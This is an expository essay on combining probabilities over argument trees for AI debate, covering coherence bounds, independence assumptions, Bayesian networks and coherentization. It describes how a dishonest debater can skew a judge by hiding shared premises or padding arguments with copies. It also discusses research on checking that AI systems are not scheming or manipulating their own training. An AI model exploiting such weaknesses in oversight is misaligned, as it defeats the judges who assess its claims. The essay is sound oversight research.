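Geometrically, the coherent sets of probabilities form a solid with flat faces and the possible outcomes at its corners. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the faces with a weather example. The probability of "warm" plus the probability of "rainy", minus the probability of "warm and rainy", can't exceed 1, because the result is the probability that at least one happens. The judge's incoherent numbers break this rule.

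Adams and Levine also used linear programming, and they deliberately did not assume that errors are independent. They wanted to know how much of an argument's force comes from logic and how much from beliefs about the world, and they counted independence as one of those beliefs. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but convincing only to someone who assumes independence.

### The cost of exact bounds

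The number of variables doubles with every extra claim, so 100 claims need about 10^30. A solver doesn't have to list them all, because some optimal solution gives nonzero probability to no more combinations than there are equations. For example, the shop's program has five equations, and each column of the table above has five cases. The difficulty is finding those few combinations.

Even testing for coherence is hard in general. Suppose the judge is certain of many compound claims such as "A is true or B is false". Those certainties are coherent only if some combination of truth values makes all the compound claims true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that computing these bounds soon becomes infeasible in real applications.

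It takes less computation to apply the simple formulas at each parent and pass only the resulting bound upward. The final bound is still valid, because every joint distribution that fits the judge's numbers satisfies the bound at each step. If the tree contains only conjunctions and every leaf appears once, the final bound is also as tight as the judge's numbers allow. It is looser than necessary when two branches share a subclaim.

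For example, suppose subclaims A and C both depend on leaf L, the claim that the test server runs the same code as the live shop. The judge gives L a probability of 0.9. A also needs leaf M, and C needs leaf N, each with a probability of 0.95. Calculating node by node gives A and C each a probability of at least 0.85, so both are true with a probability of at least 0.70. But this double-counts the 0.1 probability that L is false. A and C together need only L, M and N, whose probabilities of being false sum to 0.2, so the correct lower bound is 0.80.

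In a long argument, people might not notice the repetition, especially if a debater words the leaf differently in each branch. Subclaims can also have a common cause that appears nowhere in the tree. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may be behind all three of their subclaims about cyberattacks. A linear program can account for such a link only if someone adds it as a constraint.

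### Ten steps, one of them false

A wide range matters most when an argument contains an error that nobody can locate, for example when a root claim needs ten subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither the debaters nor the judge can tell which.

This example is adapted from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A debater claims that a large number is prime and supports this with ten subclaims, each that a certain range of smaller numbers contains no factor of the large number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. If the number is the product of two different primes and the ten ranges together run from 2 to its square root, exactly one range contains a factor, but for a large enough number neither debater can find out which.

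If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and the judge has no evidence about which one, the right probability for each is 0.9. A judge who gives these ten numbers is perfectly calibrated, since nine of the ten subclaims are true. The ten doubts of 0.1 sum to 1, so coherence allows the conjunction any probability from 0 to 0.9, even though its true probability is 0 because one subclaim is false.

The same ten numbers also fit a sound argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true if a particular document is genuine and all are false if it is forged, and the chance of forgery is 10%. Each subclaim again has a marginal probability of 0.9, and so does their conjunction. A judge who has only the marginals can't tell this argument from the one with the hidden error.

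Conditional probabilities would distinguish the two cases. If exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, the first has a probability of 9/10. If the first is true, the false one is among the other nine, so the second has a probability of 8/9. Given that all earlier subclaims are true, the third has a probability of 7/8, and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth. If the first nine are all true, the tenth must be false, so its probability is 0 and so is the product. In the document example, every probability after the first is 1, so the product is 0.9.

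Asking judges about pairs of subclaims would also work in principle. If exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, any two are both true with probability 0.8, and so both false with probability 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0. Since no two are false together, the probability that at least one is false is the sum 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the conjunction has probability 0.

But this result is very sensitive to small errors. If the judge says 0.81 for each of the 45 pairs instead of 0.80, the conjunction can coherently have any probability from 0.09 to 0.45. At the low end, there is a 0.09 probability that no subclaim is false, a 0.90 probability that exactly one is, and a 0.01 probability that all ten are. At the high end, the probabilities are 0.45 for none, 0.10 for exactly one and 0.45 for exactly two. Asking about pairs would therefore reveal the error only if the judge could tell 80% from 81%.

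## Independence assumptions and Bayesian networks

The simplest way to estimate a conjunction's probability is to multiply the marginal probabilities of its parts. In the ten-step example, this gives 0.9^10, or about 0.35, although the true probability is 0.

Multiplying the subclaims' probabilities is correct if the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others. The steps in the ten-step example are not independent, because the correct probability of each step, given that the earlier ones are true, falls from 9/10 for the first to 0 for the last. A judge would hardly notice the difference between the early probabilities and 0.9, but the first nine multiply to 0.1, compared with 0.39 under independence.

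Assuming independence gives the right expected number of false subclaims, which is one. But it also implies that the number varies, with a 35% chance of none, a 39% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The judge never gave the 35% figure, which comes entirely from the independence assumption.

The forged-document example has the same ten marginals, so assuming independence and multiplying them again gives 0.35. This is too low, because the conjunction has a probability of 0.9.

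### Needed claims and redundant evidence

The direction of the error also depends on how the parent claim uses its support. Take four subclaims with a probability of 0.9 each. The parent may need all four, or any one of them may be enough:

| How the four subclaims are related | Parent needs all four | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No two are ever false together | 0.6 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.66 | 0.9999 |
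| All true or all false together | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row applies if all four rest on one shared assumption. Treating them as independent then puts the doubt about the parent at 0.34 instead of 0.1 if the parent needs all four, and at 0.0001 instead of 0.1 if any one is enough. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore much more dangerous when the evidence is redundant, because it understates the doubt by a factor of 1,000.

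In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI safety research. They imagine that AI agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If the papers were independent, they would together make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how such systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

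Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and all ten papers mislead in that case, the chance is at least 5%. Assuming independence can therefore make the combined conclusion thousands of times too confident, even when each paper's stated uncertainty is correct.

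Bowkis and colleagues trace such links to agents with the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research with the same methods and assumptions. The links can also change suddenly. If the next system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but it requires trusting someone to pick the right ones.

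Bloomfield and Rushby handle the problem in safety cases by using a different formula for each kind of support. Suppose three subclaims have probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, so the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Adding the doubts gives the parent claim a probability of at least 0.55, and multiplying the probabilities gives 0.61. Multiplying the doubts, which suits independent evidence when any one item is enough, gives 0.997. In this example, the choice of formula changes the result far more than any likely correction to the three probabilities would.

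In their unreachable-code example, testing leaves 5% doubt and static analysis leaves 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply that confidence by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, because the last step treats the parent claim as false whenever the methods are not adequately diverse and independent. If testing would still give 95% confidence in that case, the weighted average over the two cases is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

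Wording subclaims conditionally can sometimes remove the problem. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example, the second subclaim is about what happens once the developer has noticed an attack, and the third is about what happens once the safety case has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the probabilities of these subclaims are already conditional, so multiplying them is exact. Multiplying confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 gives 0.22. But the judge must also allow for the team and budget that affect all three subclaims, since a team that is good at noticing attacks is probably better than average at responding to them.

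### Multiplying in practice

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested multiplying subclaim probabilities on tasks that AI agents had attempted. A language model read the record of each attempt and split the claim that the agent had succeeded into a tree of subclaims that were each necessary and together sufficient. It then gave each leaf a probability in a separate query, and the product of these was the estimated probability of success.

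The results were much better calibrated than a single overall judgment. With one model, the average gap between stated probability and success rate was 0.09 to 0.13 on three sets of tasks, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when the same model gave one probability for the whole task.

King and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the same leaf probabilities. On a set of office tasks, the gap was 0.13 for the product, 0.22 for the lower bound obtained by adding up the leaves' doubts, 0.28 for the lowest leaf probability and 0.51 for the average. They take this as support for treating the leaves as roughly independent.

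Another explanation is that the leaf probabilities were too high and multiplying happened to lower them by about the right amount. Two results suggest this. First, the lowest leaf alone was slightly better than the product at scoring successful attempts above failed ones, so the product's advantage came from its overall level. Second, that level depended on the model. The agents completed 39% of the office tasks in the main test, and the products averaged 0.39 with one model but only 0.15 with another.

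A single misjudged leaf can also make the product of the leaf probabilities far too low. In one case, an agent entered an invalid value, corrected it and completed the task. The tree included the mistake but not the correction, so one leaf got a probability of 0.10 and the root got only 0.08.

To look for dependence, King and colleagues had models check whether any subclaim implied or contradicted another under the same parent. Between 77% and 97% of pairs passed, depending on the tasks and models. King and colleagues note that passing does not establish independence. Every pair in the ten-step example would pass, because the claim that one range of numbers contains no factor neither implies nor contradicts the same claim about another range.

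Even a perfect check of every pair of claims could miss a dependence because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group of claims can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and claims that the first landed heads, that the second landed heads, and that the two landed differently. Each claim has a probability of 0.5, and any two are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.125, but the three claims cannot all be true.

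### A network with a shared premise

A Bayesian network shows which claims depend on which. Each claim is a node, and arrows point to it from the claims its probability directly depends on. The joint distribution over all the claims is the product of each claim's probability given the claims that point to it.

The shop example needs such a network if A and C both depend on leaf L, the claim about the test server. To keep the network small, suppose that the tax table (B) is independent of all three. Then:

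P(L, A, B, C, R) = P(L) × P(A given L) × P(B) × P(C given L) × P(R given A, B and C)

A and C are now independent only once L is settled. If L is false, both become less likely together. The judge gives these answers:

| Claim | Arrows from | The judge's probabilities | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: server runs the live code | None | 0.9 | 1 |
| A: basket function | L | 0.95 if L is true, 0.5 if false | 2 |
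| B: tax table | None | 0.7 | 1 |
| C: transfer to the bank | L | 0.95 if L is true, 0.5 if false | 2 |
| R: customers pay the right amount | A, B, C | 0.9 if all are true; multiply by 0.2 if A is false, 0.5 if B is false, 0.2 if C is false | 4 |

The last row uses a shortcut called noisy-AND. A full table for R would need eight probabilities, one for each combination of A, B and C. Noisy-AND needs one probability for the case where all three are true, plus the chance, for each subclaim, that its failure does no harm. For example, the judge gives a 50% chance that an outdated tax table does no harm. The whole network needs ten answers from the judge, compared with 31 for a joint distribution over five claims.

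The probability of R takes three steps to calculate:

1. **If L is true:** A is true with probability 0.95, or false but harmless with probability 0.05 × 0.2, which makes 0.96. C has the same figure. For B it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. R then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.96, or about 0.705.
2. **If L is false:** The figure for A and C falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. R has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 0.275.
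3. **Overall:** 0.9 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.275 is about 0.66.

Some of the ten answers affect R much more than others, so the judge can put more effort into those. Lowering the 0.9 for support to 0.8 reduces R from 0.66 to 0.59, and lowering the probability of L from 0.9 to 0.8 instead reduces R to 0.62. The chance that an outdated tax table does no harm is hard to judge, and R ranges from 0.55 to 0.78 as that chance goes from 0 to 1. R stays between 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the probability of A if L is false.

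A drawback of noisy-AND is its assumption that a second failure can only make R less likely. It gives R a probability of 0.18 if only one of A and C is false, and 0.036 if both are. But two errors can cancel out, as when a later step adds a delivery charge that the basket function left out.

The shared premise hardly changes the result in this network, since treating A and C as independent, with the same marginals, would give R a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.66. The effect is much larger when evidence is redundant. Suppose three sets of tests, all run on the same server, support A. If L is true, each has a 0.9 chance of establishing A, and if L is false, none can. The probability that at least one establishes A is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1³), or about 0.90.

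The usual shortcut for redundant support is noisy-OR, which multiplies the chances that each line of support fails. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) gives a version that uses the probability of each group of premises:

P(claim) = 1 − Π (1 − wᵢ × P(groupᵢ))

Here wᵢ is the strength of group i, and Π multiplies the terms for all groups. With every strength and probability set to 0.9, the formula gives 0.993 for the three sets of tests. It counts L three times, as if there were three servers, so it gives a doubt of 0.007 when the right figure is about 0.10.

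The correct method is to treat L as true, then as false, and average the results, as in the three steps above. Each further shared premise can double the number of cases. Belief propagation, which usually needs less computation, passes probabilities between neighbouring claims until they stop changing. But a shared premise usually creates a loop in the network, and then the probabilities may keep changing or may converge to a wrong answer.

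Larger networks also need many more answers. The health-service network in *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) has only eight variables but needs 99 separate probabilities. The paper describes collecting these numbers as the main obstacle to using such networks, and uses a language model to supply them.

### What a coherent network can hide

A Bayesian network is always coherent, because any valid probabilities in its tables define a joint distribution, so it can hide a judge's contradictions. A network with an arrow from A to B requires the probability of B if A is true and the probability of B if A is false. For the judge who gave A 0.8, B 0.7 and "A and B" 0.3, these might be 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and, say, 0.5. The network then gives B a marginal probability of 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which hides the 0.7 the judge would have given if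 asked directly.

Mistakes in the tables are just as hard to see, because a network with a wrong entry is as coherent as one with the right entry. Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to assess whether a program that passed its tests is correct. A test oracle decides whether each output is right. Arrows run from the specification to the program and the oracle, and from both of those to the test result. Their printed table gives a faulty program a 30% chance of passing if the oracle is also faulty. They report that a faulty program passes 33.07% of the time overall, but the printed numbers give about 14%. Replacing the 30% entry with about 86% would produce the reported figure. The slip does not change their conclusion that the oracle is a weak point, and they say that the numbers are unrealistic.

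A missing dependence can do more damage. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested a published network pattern that has one node for how often a system fails, another for how severe its failures are, and arrows from both to its safety. They compared two systems. In the first, catastrophic failures are very rare and common failures are mild. In the second, the common failures are catastrophic, so the risk is at least 100,000 times as high. The network gives both systems the same safety because frequencies and severities have the same distributions in each, and the pattern does not record which severity goes with which frequency.

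Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument, five of them based on Bayesian networks, and found implausible results for nine. One network gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence that its list of hazards was complete was set at 85%. When they lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

Other techniques gave results that depended on how the argument was divided. One that does not use Bayesian networks gave a system a safety score of 0.77 despite evidence that one of its twenty hazards was out of control, because strong evidence about the other nineteen outweighed it. When Graydon and Holloway described those nineteen as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, although the system had not changed. A debater who can choose how many subclaims to make could easily exploit this.

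The work required is another obstacle. One of the network techniques needs twelve nodes, nine probabilities and a further table for every step of reasoning, and a real safety argument can have thousands of steps. Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the twelve techniques they examined was reliable enough for deciding whether to put a system into service. They wanted tests of whether different people get similar results, whether equivalent arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

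Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence in an argument only after confirming that it is logically sound. They would reject a system with 0.1% confidence in its list of hazards before doing any arithmetic. This deals with a single very weak subclaim, but not with the ten-step example, where each subclaim looks 90% likely and a judge might accept all ten.

They also argue that nobody can derive a useful network automatically from an argument, because the argument doesn't record how its subclaims depend on each other. One technique that Graydon and Holloway reviewed copies the shape of the argument into a network, so the network has no arrows between subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple formulas for most steps and a hand-built network where subclaims have complex links.

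### Graphs drawn by language models

Language models can now help build Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses models to propose the arrows, with or without data. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), one model writes four beliefs related to a proposition and draws the arrows, and a second model scores all 32 combinations of truth values for the five statements. These scores determine the network's probability tables. If a combination never occurs, the method enters 0.5 for the probability that depends on it, and readers of the finished table can't distinguish this default from a real estimate of 0.5.

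*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree of claims to detect false statements by language models. A model expands a statement into related claims and gives each a confidence score. The method treats the scores as noisy evidence about which claims are true, and uses labelled examples to measure how noisy they are. In one dataset, 65% of true statements scored at least 0.9, but so did 32% of false ones, so such a score only doubles the odds that a statement is true. The method was 3% to 9% better than earlier ones at detecting false statements.

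The method still needs an assumption about how subclaims fail. When a false statement splits into parts that are jointly equivalent to it, the method treats every combination with at least one false part as equally likely. With ten parts, only ten of the 1,023 such combinations have exactly one false part, so the method gives a single hidden error a probability of about 1%.

This method would fail badly in the ten-step example. Suppose a model gives each of the ten subclaims a score of at least 0.9. If the root is true, the probability of ten such scores is 0.65^10, or about 0.013. If the root is false, that probability averages about 0.0007 over the 1,023 combinations. Starting from even odds, and leaving out the score for the root itself, the method gives the false root a probability of about 95% of being true. Hou and colleagues designed the method for short factual statements, where a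 single hidden error among many steps may matter less.

The measured noise may not carry over to new tasks either. When King and colleagues combined their leaf probabilities with this method, the calibration gap was smaller than with multiplying on programming tasks (0.07 versus 0.11) but larger on office tasks (0.25 versus 0.13).

Other systems build trees of arguments for and against a claim. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) has a language model write the arguments and score them, then applies a rule that combines the scores into a confidence in the claim. In *MArgE* (2025), several models each write a tree, and the system can merge arguments that are similar in meaning. Merging matters because three models trained on much the same text may offer the same argument in different words, and counting it three times would treat the copies as independent evidence. But merging by meaning does not detect when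 different arguments share an unstated premise.

*ANCHOR* (2026) uses Bayesian inference to combine factors written by a language model. It warns that biased or invented structures can pass into the network, which is a risk for all these designs. It recommends human oversight and regular audits, and says that anyone using it for high-stakes decisions should first make it robust to adversarial inputs.

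### Graphs drawn by opponents

In a debate, the people or systems who know enough to draw the graph also want to win. A debater with redundant evidence gains by leaving a shared premise out of the graph, which raises the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.993 in the example with three sets of tests. A debater attacking an argument that needs all its subclaims also gains by leaving out a premise they share. With four needed subclaims, this can lower the result from 0.9 to 0.66.

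The two debaters want opposite things, so one solution is to let each add to the other's graph. If one debater presents the three sets of tests as independent, the other can add their shared premise, L, and ask the judge how likely it is. The judge then only has to assess L, not find it. Barnes and Christiano's conditioning rule achieves part of this without a graph, because both debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers are right.

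This works only if the opponent can identify the link. A network would give the right answer for the ten-step argument if it had one extra node, representing which range contains the factor, with an arrow to each subclaim. But someone has to know that exactly one step is false. In most obfuscated arguments, the honest debater knows that something is wrong but does not know how many steps are false or how they are related.

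Debaters can also abuse the right to add nodes. When a true claim rests on redundant evidence, a dishonest opponent could suggest ten possible common causes of failure, each with a plausible probability of 5%. Together, these could raise the judge's probability that the claim is false by up to 0.5. The other debater could dispute each one, but that takes ten more debates, and the judge may be no better at assessing an obscure common cause than the original claim.

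Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods for supervising AI with AI, including debate, lack a satisfactory way to combine the answers to subtasks when those answers are correlated probabilities. They note that debate splits a claim into a deductive argument, which makes the answers easy to combine. An overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe does not have that form, because it depends on many uncertain findings that may be wrong for the same reasons.

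This criticism fits the original debate design well but applies less fully to the prover-estimator protocol, where the estimator's joint distribution can represent any dependence among the subclaims of one parent. But the next round tests only one marginal probability from that distribution, so a debate can end without anyone examining the dependence.

Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian networks in safety cases as a possible source of techniques, but they do not offer a replacement. They propose testing whether AI agents can predict sets of correlated events. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, from which another agent would try to predict the original findings. Human reviewers would then have fewer results to combine and fewer links between them to consider.

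## Repairing incoherent probabilities, and what it gains

If a judge gives 0.8 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.3 to "A and B", at least one number has to change before they can be combined. Asking the judge to reconsider may not help, because the judge may not know which number is wrong, or the numbers may come from three people who each assessed one claim. Coherentization makes the smallest change that restores coherence, without trying to find the mistake.

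The usual version, which Osherson and Vardi proposed in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, measures a change by adding up the squared differences in the probabilities.

### The nearest coherent set

The judge's three probabilities are the coordinates of a point outside the solid of coherent sets that Hess and Levine describe. The point lies beyond only one face, the one for the rule that A plus B, minus "A and B", can't exceed 1. Here the total is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2. The shortest way back to the solid is a straight line at right angles to that face, which changes all three numbers by the same amount, x. A and B go down by x and "A and B" goes up by x, so the total falls by 3x. It has to fall by 0.2, which makes x about 0.067:

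| | Judge | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.8 | 0.733 |
| **B** | 0.7 | 0.633 |
| **"A and B"** | 0.3 | 0.367 |

Only one joint distribution matches the new numbers. It gives 0.367 to both being true, 0.367 to only A, 0.267 to only B and 0 to neither, although the judge never said that A and B could not both be false. When a judge's probabilities break a limit like this one, the nearest coherent point usually lies exactly on the limit, so at least one combination of truth values gets a probability of 0. That 0 is therefore not a finding about the shop.

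Other measures of distance give slightly different repairs. Binary KL divergence, which corresponds to the logarithmic scoring rule, gives 0.743, 0.628 and 0.372. The choice matters more when the judge is nearly certain of a claim. In one of Hess and Levine's examples, exactly one of three claims is true and the estimates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. KL divergence changes these to 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89, while squared distance changes them to 0, 0.305 and 0.695. KL divergence therefore lowers the near-certain estimate much less, which is sensible if the judge had good grounds for 99%, but not if a debater talked the judge into it.

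### A better score however the facts turn out

Repairing the numbers does more than make them usable. Under the quadratic rule, the total penalty for the three probabilities falls in all four possible cases:

| What is true | Penalty before | Penalty after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.620 | 0.607 | 0.013 |
| Only A | 0.620 | 0.607 | 0.013 |
| Only B | 0.820 | 0.807 | 0.013 |
| Neither | 1.220 | 1.073 | 0.147 |

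For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever turns out to be true. De Finetti showed this for the quadratic rule, and Predd and colleagues proved it for every proper scoring rule. If a set is already coherent, any other set has a higher total penalty in at least one case.

The quadratic penalty is the squared distance from the judge's point to the corner that represents the truth. The repair moves the judge's point to the nearest coherent point. The line between the two meets the solid at a right angle, so the whole solid lies on the far side of that meeting point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the repair therefore reduces the squared distance to every corner by at least the squared length of the line, which is 3 × 0.067², or 0.013. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a different measure of separation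 that has the same property, so the best repair can depend on the rule.

The theorem covers only unconditional probabilities. If the judge gives probabilities for A, B given A, and "A and B", the third must be the product of the first two, and the sets of numbers that obey this rule don't form a solid with flat faces. For example, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, and so are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, but their averages, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, are incoherent because 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. Collins and colleagues repaired such conditional probabilities with a numerical search, but the proofs that the nearest coherent set is unique and always scores better apply only when the rules use just addition and subtraction. It is therefore safer to check a judge's chain of conditional probabilities by asking about "A and B" directly.

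### Why the root claim can get worse

Only the root's probability decides the debate, so its accuracy matters more than the total penalty over all the claims. A repair can lower the total and still make the root less accurate. Suppose the root claim is "A and B" and only A is true. The repair raised the root's probability from 0.3 to 0.367, so its penalty rises from 0.090 to 0.134. The penalty for A also rises, from 0.040 to 0.071, but the total falls because the penalty for B drops from 0.490 to 0.401.

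No repair can guarantee a more accurate probability for the root claim. On its own, 0.3 is a coherent probability, so by the second half of the theorem no other number is more accurate both if the claim is true and if it is false. Giving the root extra weight doesn't help either, because it only keeps the root close to the judge's figure, whether that figure was right or wrong. With a weight of 100 for "A and B" and 1 for each of the others, the root moves only from 0.3 to 0.301.

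Repair should still make the root's probability more accurate if the judge's errors are random. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the coherent set nearest to the judge's numbers by squared distance is also the most likely original set, if the judge started from coherent probabilities and independent errors of similar size then changed each number. There is little reason to assume this in a debate. A dishonest debater arguing for the root spends most of the debate persuading the judge of A and B, so the errors are likely to be in the probabilities of A and B, making them too high. The judge's 0.3 for the root may come from a sound suspicion that something is wrong, but repair treats it as just as prone to error as the other two numbers and raises it.

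How far the root rises also depends on how finely the debater has divided the argument. Suppose the judge gives 0.95 to each of two premises and 0.1 to their conjunction. The repair raises the conjunction to 0.367. If the debater instead offers ten premises at 0.99 each, the total doubt is still 0.1, but the conjunction rises only to 0.173 because the ten premises absorb most of the conflict, falling to 0.917 each. In techniques for safety arguments, Graydon and Holloway found a similar dependence on how an argument divides its evidence.

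### Repairing a tree one node at a time

Finding the nearest coherent probabilities for a whole tree is at least as hard as testing the tree for coherence, so it soon becomes infeasible as the tree grows. The scalable algorithm of Predd and colleagues avoids this by repairing small groups of related claims in turn. It replaces the first group's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, does the same for each later group using the updated numbers, and returns to the first group after the last. In an argument tree, a natural group is a parent and its children.

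To see this in the shop example, suppose that B, the claim that the tax table is up to date, holds exactly when two leaves are true:

- **B1:** The table matches the tax authority's last known notice.
- **B2:** The authority has issued no newer notice.

The judge gives each leaf 0.95. B should then be at least 0.9, but the judge has given it 0.7. There are now two conflicts, one between A, B and the root "A and B", and one between B and its leaves. The algorithm repairs them alternately:

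| | A | B | Root | B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.950 |
| Root's group repaired | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.950 |
| B's group repaired | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.367 | 0.861 |
| Root's group again | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.396 | 0.861 |
| B's group again | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.396 | 0.851 |
| Final values | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.850 |

The first repair lowered B, but the leaves then raised it, which raised the root again on the next round. The result is a rough compromise between the judge's doubts about the root and confidence in the leaves, and B ends where it started.

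In this example, the final values are also the nearest coherent set for the whole tree. In general, repeated repairs converge to numbers that are coherent within each group but need not be the nearest such numbers. Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by keeping track of earlier adjustments. Predd and colleagues prove that, even without this correction, no round can increase the total quadratic penalty, whatever the facts turn out to be, so stopping early can't leave the total worse than it was at the start.

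The algorithm repaired a panel's 1,598 probability estimates in about ten seconds on a computer from the early 2000s, compared with several hours for an earlier method. When it repaired each person's estimates separately, it was almost as accurate as the exact solution, with an average penalty of 0.273 compared with 0.272.

Local coherence is enough to make the whole tree coherent when each claim appears only once in it. Two neighbouring groups then share a single claim, such as B above. If that claim has the same probability in both groups, their joint distributions can be combined into one by treating the other claims in one group as independent of those in the other, given the shared claim. Repeating this along the branches produces a joint distribution for the whole tree.

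Checking claims in pairs is not enough when claims in different branches also constrain each other. Suppose a customer paid £2 too much and the debate considers three explanations: a fault in the basket function, an outdated tax table, and a fault in the transfer to the bank. The judge gives each explanation a probability of 0.5 and is certain that no two are both correct. Any two of these probabilities are coherent because they sum to 1, but all three together sum to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations can't sum to more than 1. An algorithm that checks only pairs would leave the probabilities unchanged, while one that put all three explanations in the same group would reduce each to a third.

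Repairing larger groups of claims together catches more of these conflicts but takes longer, and someone has to know that the claims are connected. A subclaim that appears in two branches under different wording causes the same problem here as it does for bounds and Bayesian networks.

### Padding an argument with copies

A debater can also exploit repair by restating a claim several times. The standard method weights every estimate equally, so a claim with five estimates gets five times the weight of a claim with one. That is reasonable if five judges assessed the claim independently, but not if one judge assessed five rewordings of it.

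Suppose the debater arguing for "A and B" restates each premise five times and the judge gives every copy of A 0.8 and every copy of B 0.7. Lowering A now means lowering five numbers, so it becomes cheaper to raise the root:

| Copies of each premise | A | B | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.671 | 0.443 |
| 20 | 0.791 | 0.691 | 0.482 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.500 |

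The root's probability has risen although the judge has learned nothing new. Padding can't raise it above 0.5, the lowest value coherent with the judge's original 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. But with enough copies of the premises, a debater can in effect make the judge's opinion of the root irrelevant. The opponent can do the reverse by copying the root. Five copies of the root and one of each premise give A 0.709, B 0.609 and the root only 0.318.

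The theorem about total scores doesn't help here, because it applies to any list of claims someone submits. The repaired numbers have a lower total penalty over all eleven estimates, but ten of those estimates concern the premises.

Merging copies before the repair would solve the problem if the software could always detect them, but the debater can reword the premises and present them as five separate arguments for the root, each with its own version of A and B. If the software treats these as ten different premises, the root's probability still rises to 0.443, because each argument raises it separately.

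A more robust approach is to limit the total weight of each source. Hess and Levine developed weights for combining experts who are each coherent but disagree. They want the result to depend only on what an expert's statements imply, not on how many implications the expert spells out. For example, a forecaster who gives clouds 70% has already implied a 30% chance of sun, assuming that sun means no clouds, so stating it should not change the result. Their method works out which other probabilities follow from an expert's statements, reduces these to a basic set, and averages the disagreement over that set instead of adding it up. An expert's total weight therefore doesn't depend on how many statements they make.

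In the shop example, we can treat the judge's answers about the premises as coming from one expert and the answer about the root as coming from another. With squared distance, the repaired values are 0.72 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.34 for the root. If each premise appears five times, the root stays at 0.34. This holds even if the software treats the copies as new claims, because the ten premises then share the weight that two had before.

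With fixed totals, the opponent can instead dilute the premises. If the opponent gets three irrelevant claims added to the first expert's list, A and B must share their weight with those claims, and the root's probability falls from 0.34 to 0.318. Someone would have to remove irrelevant claims before the repair. The judge's answers also have to be split into coherent sources first, and the split affects the result, since counting the three original answers equally gave 0.367.

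Ideally, the weights would reflect how much evidence lies behind each probability. Hess and Levine justify weights of this kind for experts who each observe a number of independent trials and report how often an event occurred. They prove that if the weights equal the numbers of trials, and the distance is KL divergence with its arguments swapped, the repaired probabilities are the ones that make the reports most likely. Under this rule, restating a premise adds no weight because it adds no trials. But a judge's opinion of a leaf rarely comes with a count of independent observations, and a debater would have an incentive to exaggerate one.

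### What repair did for real judgments

Experiments since the 1990s have tested whether repairing people's probabilities makes them more accurate. In *Probability bootstrapping* (1997), Osherson, Shafir and colleagues fitted coherent probabilities to people's incoherent judgments in two domains, and the fitted numbers were closer to the observed frequencies than the original judgments were. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (2001), Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates about simple and compound weather events. No student's answers were coherent, but there were coherent sets of probabilities close to those answers, and these were reliably more accurate under the quadratic rule.

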